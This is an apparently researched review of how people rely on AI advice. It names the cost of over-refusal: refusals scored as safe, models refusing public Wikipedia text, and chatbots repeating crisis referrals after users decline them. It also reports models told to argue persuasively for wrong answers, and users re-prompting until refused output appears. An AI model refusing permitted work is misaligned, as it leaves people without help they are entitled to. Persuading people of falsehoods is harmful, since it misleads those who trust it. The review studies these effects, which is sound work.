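*Feedback* here means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but without it the record made no detectable difference. In the last row, the difference between the always-wrong adviser's 48% and the reliable adviser's 38% is not statistically significant (p = 0.351). With 97 people in that comparison, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong adviser to about 10 points in favour of the reliable one.

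The last two rows come from a single experiment in which researchers assigned feedback at random, so they are the best evidence of what feedback does. Participants had answered the final question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser then always argued for the wrong answer. It talked 67% of people out of their right answer when they had received feedback confirming that its earlier advice was right, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. The feedback seems to have made people more likely to accept the adviser's one wrong answer.

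On the last question alone, with feedback, the adviser with the better record did more harm. But that adviser had argued for the right answer on the first four questions and the other adviser had not, so this isn't a reversal overall. Without feedback, the result on the last question was null. A test of the first four answers would have scored one adviser at 100% and the other at 0%, yet people relied on both about equally afterwards.

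Everyday information seeking mostly resembles the condition without feedback. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to notice an error. Advice about diet, money or a career may take years to prove right or wrong. When a job application fails, the chatbot's advice is only one of many possible reasons. Many questions about history, politics or other people never get a definite answer. People should learn faster when the result is soon clear, as with directions to a shop or a command that either works or doesn't.

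Jones and colleagues expected people to recognize a bad adviser without feedback, for instance by noticing implausible arguments. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the reliable one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as readily on the last question. People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject answered more accurately at the start, but were no harder to persuade.

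True answers had some advantage over false ones, but mainly with people who were already confident, and unsure people are the most likely to ask a chatbot. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimate that the adviser was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if a participant was 90% confident, and about 1 point if the participant was 50% confident.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. GPT-5 was already highly persuasive in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Trust in these systems seems to start high and fall only when people see evidence of errors.

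These results probably overstate how easily a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. The models had instructions to argue for false answers as persuasively as possible, whereas an ordinary chatbot is usually wrong by accident and may drop its claim when challenged. Participants earned nothing extra for being right. In the first two experiments, the last question was the one they were least sure about among either those they had got right or those they had got wrong. People that unsure might switch answers about 40% of the time by chance. The third experiment avoids this problem but covers only five short conversations with students at one American university.

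### Right answers lost after reading an analysis

In a study with more recent models and no instruction to mislead, most people who changed their answers benefited. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered sample questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 responses, but remained below the models' own accuracy of 65.0%.

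| Model | Right on its own | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference-trained | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
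| Tülu 3 8B, trained on examples | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

Every model helped people more often than it harmed them, but people gave up some right answers after reading analyses from every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's zero may be partly luck. The study averaged fewer than 120 responses per model, so a true rate of about 2% would not be surprising. The models with high scores did more good than those with low scores, and the table shows no reversal.

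Some of the harm would not show up in a test of the models' accuracy. Participants who began with the right answer abandoned it in 10.3% of cases when the model was wrong, and in 5.6% of cases even when it was right. One participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after focusing on a phrase in the analysis about the normal cell cycle. Cheng and colleagues call this *rhetorical misalignment*, meaning that a model presents information in a way that leads people to a worse decision than the information supports.

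The experiment is weak evidence that wording led participants to abandon right answers. Every participant saw an analysis, so no group reconsidered their answers without one, and some people change right answers to wrong ones on their own. Participants also explained their changes after learning the correct answer, which may have influenced their explanations. The most common reason, in 58.9% of the cases that Cheng and colleagues classified, was deference to the AI as an expert source, which is closer to overtrust than to a problem with particular wording.

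To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers had other language models play the decision-maker and gave them the same information in different words. The wording changed the simulated decisions. But simulated patients were poor stand-ins for real ones in Bean's trial, and the same may be true of these simulated decision-makers. A firmer test would randomly assign real people to different wordings of the same correct analysis.

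## More accurate systems and less careful users

In Cheng's study, the models that scored higher also helped people more. But the best-known evidence that a more accurate system can leave its users worse off comes from an experiment with recruiters.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to decide whether to interview each candidate based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer.

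Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from one of three randomly assigned systems, and their instructions stated how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the system | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) |
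|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The 85% system was ten points more accurate than the 75% one, but its users' decisions were one point less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The true difference could plausibly range from about four points in favour of the weaker system to two points in favour of the better one. The confidence-weighted score gives more credit for confident right decisions and less for confident wrong ones. On that score, the weaker system's users did better by 0.2 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The better system therefore had no detectable benefit for the accuracy of users' decisions, and only the confidence-weighted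 score suggests a reversal.

Popular accounts of the experiment are more definite. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and doesn't mention that the difference in plain accuracy was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), describes recruiters with high-quality AI as making worse decisions than those with no AI. They actually did about two points better, though that difference could also be due to chance.

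In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The 75% system made recruiters take ten seconds longer, though they did not open significantly more sections of the applications. The weaker software seems to have made recruiters more careful than usual, whereas the paper's title suggests that good software made them careless.

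The effect came mostly from experienced recruiters. Among the 113 who reported considerable experience in recruitment, the confidence-weighted score was 0.23 points higher with the 75% system than with the 85% one, compared with 0.05 points higher among the other 49. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect system than the others did, 11 percentage points compared with 17, probably because they overruled it more often.

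Collins points out that the 85% accurate system would have beaten its users by more than ten points on its own. On this view, the recruiters overrode it too often. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figures. They described one system as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". The experiment therefore can't show whether recruiters responded to the numbers or the wording, and Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate.

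The figures for how often recruiters followed the software are also hard to reconcile with the figures for the recruiters' accuracy. If both are right, recruiters corrected about half of the errors made by the 85% accurate system and about 95% of those made by the 75% accurate system. Correcting 95% is implausible for people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model of effort. Suppose checking a recommendation always gives the right answer, but the recruiter dislikes checking as much as a 20% risk of a mistake. If the system is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter will check everything and make no errors. If it is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter will check nothing, and all of the system's errors will get through. The recruiter is better off with the second system, because they mind a 15% risk of a mistake less than the effort of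 checking, but the employer and the candidates, who don't do the checking, are worse off.

The model depends on the assumption that checking always works. Recruiters in the experiment were much less reliable than the 85%-accurate system, so extra care could easily have led them to overrule good recommendations.

### Updates that move the errors

Users can also do worse with a more accurate system without becoming less careful, if it makes mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The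 doctor doesn't know this and accepts its wrong predictions.

Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. Since developers rarely know what each user trusts, they also define a score that ignores the user:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

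A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

In a game that tested the idea, online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An assistant suggested an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right suggestion and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%.

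An incompatible update can cost a player most of their earnings. Suppose 20 of 100 objects are blue squares, and a player has learned to accept every suggestion except those on blue squares. With the old assistant, the player earns 80 × $0.04 = $3.20. Now suppose the new assistant gets all the blue squares right and makes its 15 errors elsewhere. A player who doesn't notice the change accepts 65 right suggestions and 15 wrong ones, and earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. The new assistant is five points more accurate, but its compatibility score is 65 ÷ 80 = 81%.

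Workers who got an incompatible update earned less than they would have with no update, while those who got a compatible one earned more. The version with the higher score therefore left its users worse off, which is a real reversal. However, it happened in an artificial game in which players could not judge the objects independently. The disruption also faded as players learned the new pattern, because they found out after every round whether they had been right. People using a chatbot seldom get such feedback, so they might take much longer to adjust.

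Incompatible updates are easy to produce by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples, then trained new versions on 5,000. In one pair, which predicted deaths in hospital, the new version was clearly more accurate overall but was correct on only 40% of the cases the old version had gotten right. In the other five pairs, that share ranged from 53% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, often with little loss of accuracy.

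### Accuracy where users rely on it

A more accurate model can be the worse teammate even if its users know exactly when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem alone. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem alone costs a further λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability *a*. If the recommendation is right with probability *p*, the expected utilities are:

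accept: (1 + β)*p* − β

solve alone: (1 + β)*a* − β − λ

A rational user therefore accepts whenever *p* is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). If the user never makes a mistake alone (*a* = 1), a wrong decision reduces utility by 1 (β = 1) and solving the problem reduces it by 0.5 (λ = 0.5), then accepting is worth 2*p* − 1 and solving the problem alone is worth 0.5, so the threshold is 0.75.

Two invented models each give advice on 100 cases. Each model's stated confidence is correct, and in 60 cases it is high enough for the user to accept the advice.

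| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the 60 cases the user accepts | 51 (85%) | 57 (95%) |
| Right in the 40 cases the user solves alone | 28 (70%) | 20 (50%) |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 79% | 77% |
| Wrong final decisions | 9 | 3 |
| Average utility per case | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Model X is more accurate than Model Y, but its advantage comes from cases where users ignore it. Its users make three times as many wrong decisions as Model Y's. Reporting accuracy separately for confident and unsure answers would reveal this problem, which a single accuracy figure hides.

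Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for expected utility, using the rule above to simulate the user. This usually raised expected utility but often lowered accuracy. When they scored each final decision only as right or wrong, however, the retrained models did worse on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. Their argument that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best teammate is sound, but they didn't find a reliable way to train a better teammate.

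People can also lose accuracy by counting the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI system both base a diagnosis on the same blood test, the system's agreement looks like a second opinion but adds no new information. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when the two sources overlap heavily, a more capable AI can make someone who commits this mistake less accurate, because there is more evidence to count twice. But the possible loss is small. By the paper's formula, someone who is right 84% of the time alone and gives the AI's evidence full weight would fall to about 83% at worst.

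### Seat belts and antilock brakes

Road safety offers a much longer record of how people respond when equipment improves. In the late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective features. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks, because accidents had become less dangerous to them. In *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, a later account published by Chicago Booth, he describes the result as more accidents but milder ones, with no net change in driver deaths. His claim is that the extra risk-taking cancelled the entire reduction in driver deaths, and it concerns rules requiring cars to have belts, not laws requiring people to wear them.

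Critics soon disputed the statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises the original claim slightly differently, as fewer deaths inside cars offset by more deaths outside them. Robertson argued that Peltzman used unsuitable death rates and poor stand-ins for the factors that mattered. When he corrected these, the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Pedestrian deaths had not changed, and Robertson found no sign of riskier driving.

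In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but the protective effect of the safety equipment was far larger. Peltzman has since called his original study "a primitive piece of work", while maintaining that critics accept the basic theory and disagree about the size of the effect.

Antilock brakes are a stronger case. They stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can keep steering during an emergency stop, and they performed very well on test tracks. Because of that performance, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, chose them to test whether drivers would offset the safety gain. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes and compared their accidents from 1981 to 1983. The cars with antilock brakes had no fewer accidents overall, though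 the types of accident differed. The researchers list inattentive driving, caused by feeling safer, among the ways drivers compensated.

American accident statistics later showed a similar pattern. The country's road-safety agency, NHTSA, reported that antilock brakes had a much smaller net benefit for cars than expected, because an apparent increase in single-vehicle accidents almost completely offset their advantage in other accidents. One suggested explanation was that drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, and the agency ran road experiments to check. The brakes themselves could also have contributed, since a driver who can still steer during a panic stop can steer off the road. The statistics therefore don't show how much of the lost benefit was due to risk compensation.

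Even antilock brakes, an unusually bad case, produced roughly a null result rather than a clear reversal. Crandall and Graham estimated that compensation cancelled only a small part of the benefit of the 1960s equipment, and Robertson estimated that it cancelled none. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review in which Hedlund concluded that compensation depends on how visible a measure is, how much people think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and whether they control the situation. Drivers can feel antilock brakes work and can choose to brake later, but few ever think about an energy-absorbing steering column.

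AI users often meet at least two of these conditions. They have a reason to check less, because checking takes effort, and they can usually decide how much to check. But a lower error rate can change their behaviour only if they notice it or hear about it.

### Whether safety claims make AI users check less

There is little direct evidence on this question. No published experiment seems to have shown people different safety scores for the same chatbot and then measured how carefully they checked its answers.

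The closest study of certificates found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing up to €100,000 of inherited money through an online bank. Each person got an automated adviser with no stated checks, one with a certificate from a well-known German inspection body, one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a human adviser.

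| | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human adviser | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly among the three automated advisers. The higher median for the proved adviser is consistent with a modest effect on behaviour, but the money was imaginary. The descriptions also stated what each certificate or proof did not guarantee, which a company's advertising might leave out. News of results had a far larger effect on trust. People told that their adviser had made 10% a year trusted it much more than people told that it had lost 3% a year, even though the text partly attributed both outcomes to the market.

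This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which learning that an adviser's first four answers were right made people much more willing to accept its wrong fifth answer. If users can see a system's track record, it may therefore reduce their care more than a certificate does.

Warnings seem to have little effect too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. The more explicit warning labels lowered trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and didn't reduce its influence.

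Features that make an answer look well supported may matter more than formal claims about safety. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a document. People who saw the document and an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more than people who saw only the document, and were worse at detecting its errors. People who saw relevant passages from the document relied on the AI less. Both the explanations and the passages made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy.

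Surveys suggest that many people already do little to check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content, and a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for reviewing research reported high trust in its unchecked output. These results are self-reported and each describes a single point in time. To show that falling error rates make people check less, researchers would have to follow the same users as their system improved, or randomly assign people to systems of different accuracy, as Dell'Acqua did.

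### When better accuracy outweighs lost care

Less careful users can still make better decisions if the system improves enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. People made less effort when the estimate was confident, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts. But the estimates helped more than the lost effort hurt, so people did significantly better with them than without them. Hiding the exact estimates to keep people alert would not have helped.

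The larger problem was that people used the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, not to distrust of the AI. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and left the others to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those other cases added almost nothing.

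The system in the experiment used GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to each level of confidence from the new model as they did with GPT-4o. If the new model's better reputation made people check less at every level of confidence, they would add even less to accuracy.

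Kong and colleagues found the same underuse in data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. The researchers estimated that ideal trust would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

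Dell'Acqua's experiment also shows that a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh users' reduced care. Recruiters with the near-perfect system spent no more time on each application than those with the 85% system, but their share of correct decisions was about ten percentage points higher because there were almost no errors left for them to miss. Newer mammography software likewise detected more cancers with less reading by radiologists. The risk of a reversal is greatest when an improvement is large enough to change how people behave but still leaves many errors for them to catch.

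## Refusals and where users go next

A refusal leaves the user with no answer to check, so the outcome depends on whether they give up, try again or turn to another source.

### Why a refusal scores as safe

A refusal test measures how often a model declines requests that its developer wants it to decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI scored replies to one set of sensitive requests, giving each reply 1 if it kept to the company's content policy and 0 if it broke it. A bare refusal contains nothing that could break the policy, so it scores 1. OpenAI writes in a short summary of the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

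Many developers also measure how helpful a model is or how often it refuses harmless requests. But these measures count an unnecessary refusal as a loss of usefulness, not as a possible cause of harm. If a chatbot won't say whether two medicines are safe together, and the user takes both anyway and is injured, the test records only an unhelpful reply.

Some refusals can hardly prevent any harm, because anyone can read the same text elsewhere. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and they changed without announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, so an August test would have been misleading about what users could learn from the model that autumn.

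### When refusing is the safer choice

To find out whether a refusal is safer, its consequences have to be compared with those of an answer. Let *s* be the share of refused users who go elsewhere, and let *h* be the chance of harm in each case. Refusing is safer only if

*s* × h(alternative) + (1 − *s*) × h(nothing) < h(answer)

The first part of the left-hand side is the harm to people who find another source, and the second is the harm to people who give up. A refusal test in effect sets the whole left-hand side to zero.

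Suppose that answering a certain question leads to harm in 2% of cases, getting the answer from another source leads to harm in 5%, and giving up is harmless. Refusing is safer if fewer than 40% of refused users go elsewhere, since 40% of 5% is 2%. If 1,000 people ask, answering them all harms 20. Refusing them all harms 10 if 20% go elsewhere, and 30 if 60% do.

The break-even share changes a lot with the other figures, all of which are invented here.

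| | h(answer) | h(alternative) | h(nothing) | Refusing is safer if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2% | 5% | 0% | Fewer than 40% go elsewhere |
| Giving up has some risk | 2% | 5% | 1% | Fewer than 25% go elsewhere |
| The other source is very bad | 2% | 20% | 0% | Fewer than 10% go elsewhere |
| The other source is less dangerous than the answer | 2% | 1% | 0% | Always |
| Giving up is riskier than the answer | 2% | 5% | 3% | Never |

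The fourth row fits many of the requests that developers worry about most. Someone who wants help with a weapon may find only vague or wrong instructions elsewhere, in which case refusing is safer no matter how many people look there. The last row could fit a person who has nobody else to ask whether a symptom is urgent. A sensitive request usually comes from a mixture of people, and a model given only the words of the request has to apply one policy to all of them.

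### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

The clearest field example of a system that turned people away is Google software that nurses in Thailand used to check photographs of patients' eyes for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients to screen but only about 200 retina specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the software's use in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

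In the existing service, nurses sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and results took up to ten weeks. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Its designers made it reject poor-quality photographs to protect that accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

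Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or who could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and that the trip was pointless. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

Rejecting a photograph works like a refusal in a safety test, because a system that gives no result cannot give a wrong one. Suppose the software rejects photographs from 200 of 1,000 patients, 20 of those 200 have a disease that threatens their sight, and a quarter of the 20 never travel to be examined elsewhere. Five cases go untreated. If another 80 patients with the disease have good photographs and the software misses the disease in 5% of them, that adds four more. An accuracy figure based on accepted photographs would count only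 those last four.

These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that the software left patients worse off overall. Patients with good photographs got an answer the same day, when they might otherwise have waited weeks. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede thought the software made the nurse "unstoppable". The overall effect depends on how many patients benefited from a faster answer and how many lost their chance of treatment because of the extra trip.

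In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the team fixed this by having eye specialists look at the rejected photographs and the patient's records before deciding whether a trip was necessary. The software could still reject bad images, but a rejection no longer automatically sent the patient away.

Referral remained common in a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, in which the system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of disease, an unusable photograph or poor eyesight. How much those referred benefited from screening depended partly on whether they reached the next clinic.

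### Safety messages in conversations about mental health

Chatbots often respond to signs of distress by declining to continue and recommending a crisis line or a professional. In a test, this is usually the right reply. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most said chatbots had helped them, but a majority also found the safety messages disruptive, and some felt rejected when they most needed support.

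One participant, Anna, had called a local crisis line before turning to the chatbot and felt that the call had not helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional, which offered her nothing new. Another participant began to avoid subjects that might set off a warning. Such self-censorship would improve a chatbot's safety record by ending the risky conversations, even though the person's problems continued.

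Many participants used chatbots because therapy was too expensive or unavailable, or had not helped, so for them h(nothing) may be well above zero. But the interviews can't show how often safety messages do harm, because the participants had chosen to use chatbots and mostly liked them, and the study had no comparison group. It also could not include anyone who had stopped using chatbots after a referral and got better care as a result.

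Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, looked for both kinds of experience. They surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed 16 of them. One user switched to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, and found it less deep but still some help. This is displacement, though nothing suggests Gemini was more dangerous. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. A third user avoided the crisis line because she feared it might send the police to her home.

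Those surveyed also rated the effects of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term, so people expected refusals to be slightly harmful at first and to make little difference later. Most of the examples came from news reports and online complaints, which probably made the ratings lower than they would be for ordinary refusals. Mental health workers gave somewhat higher ratings than users did, and those interviewed generally supported sending people to human care because they did not trust a chatbot in a crisis.

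A referral would be more likely to work if the chatbot knew what was stopping the user from seeking help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts in which the user turned down a suggestion to seek outside help. The chatbots sent 8,818 replies urging outside help again, but they asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of these. In 53.6% of conversations, the chatbot recommended help again after the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 99.3% of its conversations, but DeepSeek V4 Pro in only 1.3%. The study does not show which approach leads more people to get care.

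### What users do immediately after a refusal

Researchers can use records of real conversations to see at least the first thing users do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared users whose request was refused with users whose nearly identical request was answered by the same model, and measured whether they sent another message. This comparison is close to an experiment because language models choose their words partly at random, so chance largely decides who gets the refusal.

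Kireyev applied the method to public records covering 15 models and got precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, the effect could have been zero. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and had shrunk to about 10 points by the January 2024 version.

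A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have exaggerated the effect of refusals for some models, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. With Koala, an early open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap fell to about 3 points after Kireyev accounted for what users had asked.

Other users keep trying with the same model. In one group of people using GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and it frequently then produced what it had just refused. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. A test that scores one reply per request overstates how well such refusals keep users from getting an answer. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries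 three times has a 49% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.8³). Attempts within one conversation are probably not independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Kireyev's method does not measure *s*, because somebody who stops writing may have given up, opened another chatbot or gone to a search engine, and somebody who keeps writing may also be using another chatbot or a search engine. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research websites. Even with the same model, the effect depended on who was using it. A refusal by GPT-4o caused a drop of 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests.

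No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed refused users to their next source and measured what happened to them there. Kireyev points out that a company can't easily run the obvious experiment, because it would have to answer some dangerous requests on purpose. Researchers could avoid that problem by combining Kireyev's method with browsing records that volunteers agree to share. The model's randomness would determine who was refused, and the records would show where those people went.

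### How the style of a refusal affects users

People may be less inclined to leave if a refusal gives them something useful. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to judge eight replies each, 3,840 in all. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine, either harmless or malicious. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The reply was a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal:

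| Style | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without specific details and doesn't mention declining |

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing somebody with a malicious motive. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. How people felt about a reply depended most on whether it matched what they had expected, and the motive made almost no difference.

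The nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely used partial compliance. Training may be part of the reason. It relies on *reward models*, programs that score replies so that a language model can learn which ones to produce. Several of the reward models scored partial compliance lower than any other type of refusal.

Participants also rated how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring displacement. But they were stating an intention about an imaginary need. A person who really wants to know something might rate a vague reply as pleasant and then look for the answer elsewhere.

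Partial compliance, as defined here, also has a risk that the ratings could not show. It looks cooperative and hides that something is missing. Someone who asks about a dangerous combination of cleaning products and gets a friendly, vague reply may assume that they now know what they need to. After a direct refusal, they would at least have known to look further. Saying openly what the reply leaves out would avoid this problem but might lose some of the goodwill.

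### What blocked websites can show

Governments sometimes cut off a source for everybody at once, which makes substitution easier to see. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose significantly, so some people evidently regained access to ChatGPT.

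The Italian block shows how quickly people may look for a way round an obstacle, but it is much weaker evidence of where users go after a refusal. People who evaded the block reached the same ChatGPT as before, so they did not have to settle for a worse alternative. The block also stopped every use of ChatGPT, most of them harmless, whereas a refusal stops one request. The researchers also measured programmers' output rather than harm.

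American age-verification laws are a closer comparison, because they affect some sources more than others. Many states now require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, but some sites ignore the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%.

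The fall and the rise are percentages of different starting totals, so they don't show that nearly everybody who left the first site went to the second. The rise would be 94% as large as the fall if both sites had started with the same number of searches, but only 47% as large if the second had started with half as many. Search totals also can't show whether the same people switched, whether they were children or adults, or whether the second site did them more harm.

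Still, the source that follows the rules loses users and a source that ignores them gains some, which is the risk that the refusal formula describes. The same could happen with chatbots if one company refuses a type of request and a less careful one answers it. The share of users who switch might be smaller than with age checks, because a refusal affects one question while an age check appears on every visit. It might also be larger, because opening a second chatbot takes a few seconds.

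### When people do not find a substitute

Research on suicide prevention gives the best reason to think that refusals can work even when alternatives exist. In *Means restriction for suicide prevention*, Yip and colleagues (2012) reviewed what happens when a society makes dangerous means harder to get, and concluded that such restrictions prevent deaths. Many people do not switch to another method, and those who do tend to choose a less lethal one.

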